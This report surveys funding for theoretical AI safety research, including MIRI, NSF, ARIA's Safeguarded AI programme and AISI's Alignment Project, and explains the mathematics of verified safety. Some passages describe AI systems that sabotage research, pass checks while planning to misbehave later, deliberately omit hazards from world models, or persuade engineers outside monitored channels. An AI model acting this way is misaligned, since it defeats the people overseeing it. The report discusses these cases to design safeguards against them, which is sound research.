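# Government and science-philanthropy funding for theoretical AI safety research

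## What theoretical AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, calls a system aligned when it operates according to human goals without unintended or harmful behaviour. The concern is mostly about future systems. Developers currently shape a model's behaviour through training and then test it, which works tolerably well as long as people can tell good output from bad. Once a system does work that its overseers cannot judge, it may learn only to pass their checks. AISI thinks today's methods are probably insufficient for more powerful systems, and cites possible early signs, in small experiments, of AI undermining its intended objectives.

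Theoretical AI safety research is work whose main product is a definition, a theorem, a model or an argument. Much other safety research is experimental, meaning that someone trains an AI model, changes something about it and measures the result. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of technical safety research, lists nine lines of theoretical work, ranging from attempts to define agency to proofs about what a training procedure achieves in the limit. These lines have so little in common that a single figure for spending on theory would leave out a lot. To trace the funding, it helps to separate the work by subject, and in particular by whether it is about agents, meaning systems that have goals and beliefs and act on them.

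Agent theory sets out to study agents themselves. Suppose a reasoner has to bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7 and has no time to compute it. A probability of one in ten seems sensible, but standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Since the digit follows from the definition of π, the only permitted answers are 0 and 1. Any real agent has finite computing power, so it faces the same problem with most of mathematics, including many facts about what its own program will do next. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty, and solving it requires defining what makes beliefs reasonable for an agent with limited computing power.

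Adjacent theory develops mathematics that agent theory also uses, but for a project whose stated subject is something other than agents. For example, an engineer who wants to prove that an AI controller will keep a power grid stable first needs a world model, a formal description of how the grid changes, including how it responds to the controller. She can assign reasonable probabilities to some things she doesn't know, such as demand on a cold evening (Bayesian uncertainty), but nobody can defend any particular probability for a kind of failure that has never happened (Knightian uncertainty). Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), asks for a modelling framework that can represent both. An agent theorist would want the same mathematics to describe an agent that cannot assign a probability to everything, but the grid project is adjacent because it makes no claim about agents.

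The rest of theoretical safety is "other theory", meaning work on verification, oversight protocols or training that makes no claim about agents as such. AISI's alignment team has concentrated on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue and, if the design is right, the winning strategy is to give honest answers. Whether honesty wins is a mathematical question about the game, and answering it doesn't require defining a goal or a belief. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the method to an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The paper calls that system an "agent", but the work is still other theory because its argument concerns whether training and oversight keep the system honest.

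### Hard cases

This report therefore classifies each project by the object named in its public description, not by its vocabulary or the kind of mathematics it uses. Most projects are easy to classify this way, but a few are not.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple 2024), the founding document of a British programme, calls the controller it aims to verify an "autonomous AI agent", which a safeguard must keep within agreed limits. In the formal part of the document, the agent is a neural network, treated mathematically as a continuous function. The proof must show that, when this function is plugged into a world model, the probability of harming someone who would have been safe had the AI done nothing stays below a bound such as one in ten thousand. That statement doesn't refer to goals or beliefs, and a proof of the same form could be written for a thermostat. Verifying the controller is therefore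 other theory, while building the world model that the proof needs is adjacent.

Theorems about incentives can count as either agent theory or adjacent work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues will apply to AI systems the tools of mechanism design, the economics of choosing rules so that parties with their own interests still behave well. One of their questions is what designers can achieve by making a system remember some things and deliberately forget others. Researchers in this field usually take the parties' preferences as given and look for good rules, so the project counts as adjacent. A theorem that systems with almost any goal will tend to seek power would count as agent theory, because it would be about the goals themselves.

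The hardest project to classify is Scientist AI, a system that its designers want to have no goals. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing it with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. LawZero trains the checker to minimise agency, which requires at least a working measure of agency, so the project involves a question of agent theory. But in AISI's description, the project is meant to help models work out which information they can trust, and to let people check more easily how the models reason. On that description, the project is not agent theory. It would be if LawZero promised a definition of agency and a proof that the trained checker lacks it.

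The rule can misclassify grants because public descriptions are short and applicants write with the funder in mind. A mathematician whose real interest is agents may well present her work as a contribution to verification. Much of this work would probably be counted as adjacent theory, so the share of agent theory is probably a low estimate, and the adjacent share gives a rough indication of how much higher the true figure could be.

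### Private money before 2023

Private donors funded most agent theory until 2023, and much of their money went through one small institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013, under the heading "Agent Foundations". Its budget in 2016 was about $2 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names its largest contributors, among them the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, the Thiel Foundation, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and anonymous Ethereum investors who gave in 2017, 2018 and 2021. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $5.4 million from Buterin and about $679,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that also funds individual researchers. Most of these donors belonged to the AI safety community or were close to it.

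Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was the biggest donor that MIRI identifies by name, giving it $14.8 million in total. It started with $500,000 in 2016, after its staff had commissioned reviews of MIRI's recent results, four out of five of them on logical uncertainty. The staff had strong reservations about the research and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year. They gave anyway partly because they thought MIRI's work would probably attract less money from traditional sources than most other research they could support. Their review suggests that this was because MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and its work often fitted no academic subfield. People with the right background were so hard to find that the staff used a single outside reviewer for one paper. A research council that relies on peer review would have had the same difficulty.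 In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a new grant of $7.7 million over two years, which together with the rest of a 2019 grant made up roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. About $1.46 million of the new grant depended on a partnership between Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, and MIRI later added a note that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership.

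### The new funders

The institutions that have started funding this work since 2023 differ from those donors mainly in how they choose what to fund. Private donors can back a small group because they trust its judgement, whereas public bodies normally have to announce a purpose, invite applications and be able to defend their choices afterwards.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a research council, meaning it funds university science through open competitions and expert review. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) offered $20 million for foundational research on systems with machine-learning components whose safety can be established with high confidence. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, gave NSF $5 million for the programme.

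Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works through programme directors, who each publish a thesis about some capability that looks out of reach and then pay teams to pursue it. Safeguarded AI, which ARIA launched in 2024, funds the mathematics and software needed to prove that AI systems stay within quantitative safety limits. David Dalrymple wrote its original thesis, and his successor Nora Ammann replaced it with a new one in May 2026. A mathematician who applies to ARIA needs a problem that serves the director's thesis, not just an important one.

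The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government institute that supports theoretical work, although its mission, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. In 2025, AISI set out its alignment researchers' plan, which is to take a proposed method, write down the argument that the method would be safe, find the missing steps, and pay specialists from established fields to supply them. Since July 2025, AISI has led the Alignment Project, an international fund that makes grants of up to £1 million, and in some cases more, for alignment research in fields from complexity theory to cognitive science.

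Schmidt Sciences, the private research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is an example of science philanthropy. It runs open calls and uses outside reviewers, much as a research council does. Its Science of Trustworthy AI programme pays for technical research that helps people understand, predict and control the risks of the most capable AI systems. In the 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences judged proposals first on whether they engaged with its published research agenda, so here too applicants start from questions the funder has written.

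In Canada, the national AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR are among the Alignment Project's backers.

These sums are large by the field's older standards. When the Alignment Project opened with £15 million, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with ARIA's £59 million and the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Transformer is a news outlet that Open Philanthropy mostly funds.) Private giving to AI safety overall is still far larger, at $400 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving alone, if the *AI safety funder bulletin* is right. The old and new funders also support some of the same people. The Topos Institute, which works on applied mathematics, lists Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, another large MIRI donor, on its *Supporters* page, alongside grants from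 NSF, ARIA and the American defence research agency DARPA.

### Why a state would pay for theory

Theory may need public support even though AI companies have far more money than any of these funders and direct access to their own models. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies often have weaker commercial reasons to pay for foundational safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off. The foundation therefore regards such science as a global public good. A theorem is close to the extreme case, because competitors can use it for free once it is published.

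ARIA has a different reason, which is that researchers' doubts can keep an idea from being tested. Dalrymple observed in 2024 that very little effort, even within AI safety, went into quantitative guarantees. Most people thought such guarantees were either impossible or too slow and too modest in value to compete with simply using the latest models. Without funding for the attempt, nobody would find out if they were wrong. ARIA's programmes are meant for this situation, because each must aim at something unlikely to happen without the agency's intervention.

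Both reasons would matter less if testing were enough. An evaluation asks a model a finite set of questions and estimates how often its answers are unsafe. It can reveal a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because users will ask other questions and build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, and no test set can cover all the possibilities. Dalrymple wanted a bound on harm that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family, which requires a proof. NSF made a similar criticism of fixed test sets in 2023, but it conceded that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs may be impossible, and it accepted rigorous empirical evidence as well as mathematics.

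The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process gives the wanted behaviour if it has enough good data, training time and network capacity. It takes this middle course because experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. The team acknowledges that such a proof is only part of the case for safety. Someone still has to show that real training comes near the limit, and that a clever system cannot choose where the small remaining share of errors falls. The team also argues that the field needs coordination, because researchers left to themselves drift towards problems that are theoretically attractive or easy to test, and leave gaps elsewhere. It thinks that once the gaps are mapped, ten times as many theorists could find work on existing alignment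 problems.

The UK government gave broader reasons for funding safety research when it announced the Alignment Project in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025): national security, lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and Britain's competitive edge. These reasons support safety research of any sort, including experiments. Nearly all the arguments for favouring theory over experiment are arguments for guarantees about particular systems or training methods. A definition of agency doesn't provide such a guarantee by itself, so agent theory would have to justify its funding to these funders as a step towards one.

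The public-good argument also separates states from companies more sharply than the Alignment Project does. The project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. This doesn't refute the argument, because a firm may reasonably give to a common pool what it would not spend alone. But some of the support for nominally public alignment research comes from the companies whose systems that research is supposed to make safe.

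## The mathematics ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme asks for

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to prove that an AI system acting in the physical world is safe. Proofs apply to mathematical objects, so proving that an AI controller won't black out a region requires mathematical descriptions of the power grid, the controller and the blackout. The programme mostly asks theorists for better ways to write such descriptions and reason about them. In 2024 Dalrymple called the intended end product a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only when there is adequate proof that the action is safe. ARIA has since stopped treating the gatekeeper as the main goal, but it has kept nearly all the mathematics.

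### How the gatekeeper would work

If a grid operator wanted an AI controller to decide, second by second, how much power each station supplies, the work would begin with the world model. Engineers and scientists would build it with help from AI assistants, which are copies of a leading AI model trained further for the job. Some assistants would draw on conversations with experts, others on scientific papers or measurements, and each would propose small changes to the shared mathematical model. People would review every change before accepting it, as programmers do with each other's code.

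Next, the people whom the controller could harm would have to agree on what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept. Their agreement becomes the specification, for example that the probability of the controller causing a blackout in the coming year must be at most one in ten thousand. For this step, Dalrymple hoped to use social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences into one decision.

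Developers would train the controller only after this, aiming for a network that performs well and is easy to verify. Another AI system would search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is quick to check and shows that the controller meets the specification. If it found a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, developers would add that situation to the training data and try again.

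The certificate would go to a checker, a small program that people have proved correct. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the certificate, because the checker would reject a faulty certificate. A few hundred lines of code are enough for such a checker, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

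If the checker accepts the certificate, stakeholders still have to decide whether the expected benefits exceed the risks before the controller is deployed. The world model might be wrong, so monitoring software would compare it with incoming data. One design, the black-box simplex architecture, also checks each action just before the controller takes it. The action goes ahead only with a proof that a simpler backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, which is safe because the check on the previous action proved that the backup could still reach a safe state.

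In this plan, the controller could be far more capable than any person, while the assistants that help write the world model and specification would stay at roughly human level.

### One language for many sciences

In April 2024 Dalrymple published a call for theorists to work on TA1.1, one part of the programme. He wanted them to define a language, or a small family of languages, in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

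Each science already has its own language. An electrical engineer describes voltage with differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity changes. A logistics planner may use a Petri net, in which tokens representing, say, lorries or orders move between places when certain conditions hold. An epidemiologist may use a Markov process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. The controller is a neural network, which is another kind of model, and Dalrymple wanted the programme's language to handle networks with a hundred million parameters without treating them as black boxes. These systems also affect each other. In one of his examples, a lockdown changes when people use electricity, so a proof about the grid may also need a model of the epidemic.

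The call therefore lists several ways of joining models. The output of one can set the parameters of another, as a weather model's output might for a model of electricity demand. Two systems can run side by side and have to agree where they meet, like two national grids that share a cable. A single system can also switch between regimes, such as normal running and emergency. Theorists would also need to compare models. A coarse model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if it leaves out detail but still allows everything the detailed model allows. A safety proof for the coarse model then holds for the detailed one too, which matters because the coarse model may be the only one small enough to reason about.

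Dalrymple also wanted version control for models and proofs, like the systems programmers use to record every change to code and merge the work of many people. Suppose a proof covers a grid with 500 substations and the operator replaces one transformer. Ideally, only the parts of the proof that involve the transformer would have to change. If every repair required a new proof of the whole grid, the certificates would always be out of date.

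Applicants did not have to address the whole list or recognise all of its terms. Mathematical modelling has split into groups that don't know each other's concepts, which Dalrymple regarded as part of the problem. Each applicant was to pick a subproblem that looked critical and define what would count as solving it, precisely enough for software to check. Dalrymple thought the combined result might, at best, matter as much as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematical theory of tables behind the database language SQL.

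### When no single probability will do

Dalrymple also wanted world models to represent ignorance as well as probability. He suggested credal sets as a starting point. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. With a credal set, an engineer can give a component's failure probability as a range, such as 0.001 to 0.003, instead of a single number, without saying which values in the range are more likely.

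Suppose that a controller takes 100 steps and that each step fails independently with the same probability, somewhere between 0.001 and 0.003. The risk of at least one failure is then about 10% at the low end (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 26% at the high end (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). If stakeholders have set a limit of 20%, the controller meets it only in models with a per-step failure rate of up to about 0.0022. A guarantee has to hold for every model in the set, so this controller doesn't get one.

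A standard Bayesian calculation would approve the same controller. An engineer who spreads her belief evenly between 0.001 and 0.003 gets an average risk of 18%, which is under the limit. But she has no evidence for spreading it evenly, and a slightly more pessimistic spread would put the risk over the limit. With a credal set, whether a system counts as safe does not depend on this kind of arbitrary choice.

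Uncertainty about the failure rate raises the worst-case risk. If the engineer can only say that the rate per step lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the worst case rises to 63%, and the controller falls far short of the safety requirement even if its true rate is 0.001. The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently. If failures can depend on each other in any way, a rate of 0.003 per step allows a total risk of up to 30%.

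Dalrymple observed in 2024 that two groups had independently found much the same mathematics. Computer scientists found it while studying programs that make both random and unpredictable choices and may never finish. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel found it in agent theory, while working on how an agent that is part of the physical world should learn about that world.

### Why category theory

The programme is betting on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, and in particular on string diagrams, which show processes as boxes and the things that pass between them as wires. Exact rules determine which ways of redrawing a diagram leave its meaning unchanged, so a person or a program can carry out a proof by moving boxes around.

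For example, a diagram might have a box for the weather, with an output wire that splits into two branches, one running to a box for wind power and the other to a box for heating demand. If one evening in ten is cold and still, and the others are mild and windy, then high demand coincides with no wind power on one evening in ten. Moving the weather box past the split gives each branch its own copy. The diagram looks nearly the same, but the wind farm and the houses now get their weather from separate random draws, so high demand coincides with no wind power on only one evening in a hundred. The rules of string diagrams for probability allow this move only when the box contains no randomness, so a modeller who follows them cannot make this mistake.

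Ammann's reason for the bet is that Petri nets, electronic circuits and several other modelling languages are all diagrams in the categorical sense. If she is right, a single framework can represent all of them, and mathematicians can define the meaning of a large diagram by giving a meaning to each box and each way of connecting boxes. The hope is that proofs would combine in the same way. One question from an ARIA workshop in December 2023 was whether safety proofs for a system's components could yield a safety proof for the whole. If they could, version control would also be easier, because a new transformer would need little more than a new proof about the transformer.

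Combining string diagrams with credal sets is difficult, though. Diagram languages usually assume that two boxes with no wire between them can run in either order with the same result, but with credal sets the order can matter. Suppose one box tosses a fair coin and the other chooses heads or tails by a process to which nobody can assign probabilities. If the choice comes first, it matches the coin exactly half the time. If the coin comes first, the choice might match it always or never, because the model doesn't rule out that the choice depends on the coin. The workshop's participants listed this as an open problem and asked whether some version of the mathematics avoids this dependence on order.

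### A certificate that covers every future

A grid controller may run for years, and no certificate could list everything that might happen in that time. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes one based on supermartingales, which does not need to enumerate these possibilities. A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises from one step to the next, like a gambler's money when the odds favour the house.

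Suppose a storm has left three power lines overloaded. Every minute, either the controller relieves one line or another line overloads. The incident ends when no lines are overloaded, and the grid blacks out if the number of overloaded lines reaches ten. The engineers know only that the chance of another overload in any minute is at most one in three, whatever has happened before.

Each situation gets a score that starts at 1 and doubles with every overloaded line, so three overloaded lines score 8 and ten score 1,024. With three lines overloaded, the next score is 16 with a probability of at most 1/3, and otherwise 4. The average is therefore at most 16/3 + 8/3 = 8, which is the current score. The same calculation works for any number of lines, so the score never rises on average, and its expected value at the end of the incident is at most 8. A blackout scores 1,024 and no outcome scores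 less than zero, so if the probability of a blackout is P, the expected score is at least 1,024 × P. P is therefore at most 8/1,024, or about 0.8%.

More formally, the certificate is a function V of the system's state. In the example, V is the score divided by 1,024. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average at any step. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. The same function covers the whole credal set, because a smaller chance of further overloads lowers the average of V. The bound can be higher than the true risk. If the chance of a further overload is exactly 1/3 every minute, the true risk of a blackout is 7/1,023, or just under 0.7%.

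A real controller has far too many possible states for anyone to guess a suitable score. Ammann's plan is to have AI search for one, for instance by training a second neural network to serve as V. The checker then only has to confirm that the conditions hold for every state the grid could reach, which she expects to take much less computation than finding V. ARIA later funded a project at the University of Birmingham on certificates of this type.

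### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main criticism of the approach is that proving something about a world model does not prove it about the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures from bugs in the landing software, but had no proof that the spacecraft would survive the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

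Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body over several years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. With a chatbot, the modeller wouldn't even know whose minds to include, because anyone might read its answers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the 2024 position paper, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people worked out directly what could go wrong.

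Defenders of the approach agree that the proofs are about a model, but reply that the model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that only specifies an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature. If the bound is correct and the danger starts above 50 degrees, the proof doesn't need a prediction of the actual temperature. For the same reason, the modeller doesn't have to measure the starting conditions exactly.

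Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat people this way too. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection, so they propose that the world model contain a set of things people might do, and that the AI system be safe for all of them. This could work for a power grid, because engineers can put an upper limit on a town's electricity use without knowing why people use it. It looks much less promising for a chatbot, because a set of everything readers might do with an answer will include harmful uses of almost any answer. The chatbot could never meet this requirement unless the modeller excluded some of those uses, which would require the kind of claims about human psychology that Dickson thinks nobody can justify.

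The position paper gives two further replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because his alternative also depends on assumptions about what could go wrong. The second is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit, and a superhuman system's predictive ability doesn't show that such a model exists.

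Dickson also takes the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero. The position paper's looser definition accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and even an estimate that is certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit. This answers Dickson's point but weakens the word "guaranteed", since such an estimate may be badly wrong when somebody relies on it.

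His claim that guarantees will cover only short periods is better supported. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down safely, or switching it to a safe mode, if no new proof is ready when the time runs out.

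### Specifications that miss the harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect world model, the specification may leave out the harm that matters. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice, and an easily measured substitute can stop tracking harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. Part of their answer is to require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A controller that has met a limit on blackouts gains nothing by reducing them further, whereas one that maximises a score always has an incentive to look for loopholes.

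They also offer a definition of harm as a starting point. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome below a default level of welfare and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Whether an event counts as harm can therefore depend on the default. Suppose a controller cuts power to one street for an hour when it could have cut power to another. It has harmed the residents if the default is an uninterrupted supply, but not if the default already allows for occasional power cuts. In Dalrymple's 2024 formula, the default is what happens if the AI does nothing. An idle controller fully satisfies this formula, so the plan also needs a separate specification of success at the task.

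Another reply is that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit one. Narrow specifications are easier still, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson's argument about viruses doesn't apply here, because a machine can compare a sequence with a list of those pathogens without simulating a human body. But the list gives no protection against a pathogen that nobody has thought of. The position paper also describes a more ambitious screening system that would keep the risk of harmful applications below a set limit for any sequence. Dickson's argument applies fully to that system, because it needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

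### The cost of proof

Formally proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes a lot of highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a test procedure comes with a bound on how much it has not yet covered. They expect AI to do most of the work, and they propose training it only on mathematics and computer science so that it learns little about the outside world. They also expect later systems to take less work, because a new controller for a grid, for example, can reuse that grid's existing world model and specification.

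Dickson doubted that AI would help with this soon enough. He may have been too pessimistic, since Ammann reported in 2026 that frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected when it planned the programme. But she concedes that a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be achievable, which is one reason for the interest in certificates like V.

Cost matters so much to the programme because developers compete. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a game in which two developers each choose between building AI with safety guarantees and building it the usual way. He assumes the usual way leads to disaster half the time and the safe way 0.6% of the time, but that the safe way brings in about a sixth of the normal economic returns for ten years. If both choose safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.66, and a developer who switches to the usual way gets 0.51.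 If both choose the usual way, each gets 0.28, and a developer who switches to safety alone gets 0.08. Neither developer gains by switching alone in either case, so whichever choice they share would persist.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of disaster. If that chance is below about a third and the other numbers stay the same, a developer does better by abandoning safety even when its rival sticks to it. Making proofs easier to produce would make the safe choice more attractive, but developers would still need to agree on how dangerous it is to abandon safety.

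### What the design assumes about the agent

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* formally defines the AI system only as a policy, a function that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. Like Dalrymple's 2024 formula, the definition doesn't refer to goals or beliefs. A world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

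This means the designers don't need to know how developers trained the system, what happens inside it, or whether it is deceptive. A system that behaves well in tests and plans to behave badly later is a serious problem for testing, because the tests may never reproduce the conditions it is waiting for. An attempt to prove such a system safe under all conditions would fail, whatever the system's reasons for behaving badly. The position paper considers a specification that refers to beliefs, under which an AI system must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which the paper considers difficult for systems whose workings people can't inspect. A specification about outcomes avoids this difficulty but needs a much more detailed world model.

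The design also assumes that the agent acts only through channels included in the world model. If a grid controller can send messages to the engineers, but the model includes only commands to power stations, the certificate doesn't cover what the controller might persuade the engineers to do. The system in use must also be the one the checker examined, so any further training requires a new proof.

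The AI assistants that help to write the world model have to be trusted more than the system that searches for proofs, because a checker can catch a false proof but no small program can compare a world model with the world. If an assistant left out a hazard, whether by mistake or on purpose, the controller could be dangerous even if every later proof were correct. Human review and the limit on the assistants' abilities protect against this. Ammann makes the related point that as AI takes over the proofs, the specifications and assumptions become what humans most need to understand.

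Agents also appear inside the world model. Dalrymple's list of models that the language should represent includes several kinds of game, in which each player acts on its own preferences. A grid controller has to deal with electricity traders and perhaps other companies' AI systems, which a modeller could describe as players in such a game. The modeller can usually take their preferences as given, as mechanism designers do.

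## The theory projects ARIA funded and its change of plan

In April 2024, Dalrymple invited theorists to apply to Safeguarded AI. He offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but ARIA funded 22 projects. Universities host 16 of them, and small organisations or independent researchers run the rest.

ARIA's list gives little more than each project's title and leader, so any sorting relies heavily on the titles. Sorted this way, one project falls under agent theory, twelve under adjacent theory and nine under other theory.

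| Subject | Project leaders | Projects | Class | Active in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How agents learn and decide | Kosoy | 1 | Agent theory | 0 |
| Models of systems, and ways to join or compare them | Bonchi, Calinescu, Hadzihasanovic, Kavvos, Myers, Rosas | 6 | Adjacent | 6 |
| Mathematics of probability | Sobocinski, Staton, Zanasi | 3 | Adjacent | 2 |
| Shared foundations for the modelling language | Corfield, Gambino, Kammar | 3 | Adjacent | 2 |
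| Specifying and verifying programs, protocols and networks | Abate, Capucci, Giacobbe, Gogioso, Komendantskaya and Atkey, Master and Mihejevs, Rajani and Orchard, Silva, Yoshida | 9 | Other | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Radu Calinescu's project at York covers both modelling and verification, and David Corfield's "Philosophical Applied Category Theory" doesn't fit any class well. Moving them would change the balance between adjacent and other theory but wouldn't add to agent theory, because none of the other 21 titles refers to goals, beliefs or decisions. Only Alessandro Abate's title mentions agents, and he proposes to certify how they behave.

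Few of the individual sums are public. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists £682,000 for Sam Staton's work on probability, £234,000 for Abate's project and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida's work on protocols for autonomous processes. These add up to just over £1 million. If they cover only the first year and ARIA kept to its ceiling, the other 19 projects shared about £2.5 million, an average of about £130,000 each.

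ARIA estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase of theory work, from September 2025 to September 2026. Dalrymple started with theory because most of the programme depended on it, but both phases together would come to £5.4 million, about 9% of the programme's £59 million. ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI*, and £3.4 million for the first phase of research on social and political questions, according to the same organisation's notice on that call.

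ARIA told applicants that the second phase would move from exploration towards a single solution, and that it hoped one of the first-phase researchers would stand out as lead author. This person would write a dissertation-length definition of the programme's modelling languages for everyone else to use.

ARIA's list gives each project's status but doesn't separate the two phases. In August 2026, a month before the second phase was due to end, 15 projects were active and seven were closed. The simplest explanation is that the 15 received second-phase money. Ten of the twelve adjacent projects were still active, against five of the nine in other theory, which fits the plan to converge on one modelling language. Kosoy's project, the only one in agent theory, was closed, but ARIA didn't necessarily reject it, since she may not have applied again. The closures probably had little to do with the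 programme's later turn to cybersecurity, because ARIA had planned to decide on the second phase in March 2025, eight months before that change.

### Learning in a world too large to describe

Vanessa Kosoy ran her project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). The project can be classed as agent theory based on her papers from this period, which study how an agent should learn and act in a world far more complicated than itself.

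Most learning theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses about the world is exactly right. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would have an astronomical number of states and the agent could never do the necessary computations.

Other agents make the problem worse, even in a simple game. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. Each wants a strategy that does well against everything in the set. But such a strategy may be too sophisticated to belong to the set, and if both players use one, both assumptions are false. Enlarging the set may not help, because the larger set may require an even more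 sophisticated strategy. Researchers call this the grain of truth problem and have only partly solved it.

Kosoy's approach allows hypotheses to be incomplete. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to predict fairly well what will happen when it moves an object. It can't do this for people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them before. A hypothesis therefore gives each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of a single distribution. The hypothesis is true as long as the real probabilities always stay inside the set, so it can be true and still be of little use for predicting what people will do.

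The agent then needs a way to choose between actions when it has only a range of probabilities. The infra-Bayesian rule, named after the theory that Kosoy and Appel developed, is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility. For a credal set C, the value of an action a is

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

where E_P[u(a)] is the utility the agent would expect from a if P were the true distribution.

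Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. Taking an umbrella gives a utility of 0.5 whether or not it rains, while going without gives 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of going without is therefore 0.8 if the probability of rain is 0.2, but only 0.4 if it is 0.6. The agent takes the umbrella because 0.5 is better than that worst case of 0.4. A Bayesian who uses a single probability of rain, 0.4, would expect a utility of 0.6 from going without and would leave the umbrella at home.

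The rule is not new, and Kosoy and Pathak note that it follows from natural axioms about preferences. Their own subject is how an agent can learn while following it. They describe learning as a game in which the agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round it picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent sees the outcome. The measure of success is regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have secured by knowing the true hypothesis from the start:

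regret = T × V* − expected total reward,

where T is the number of rounds and V* is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis.

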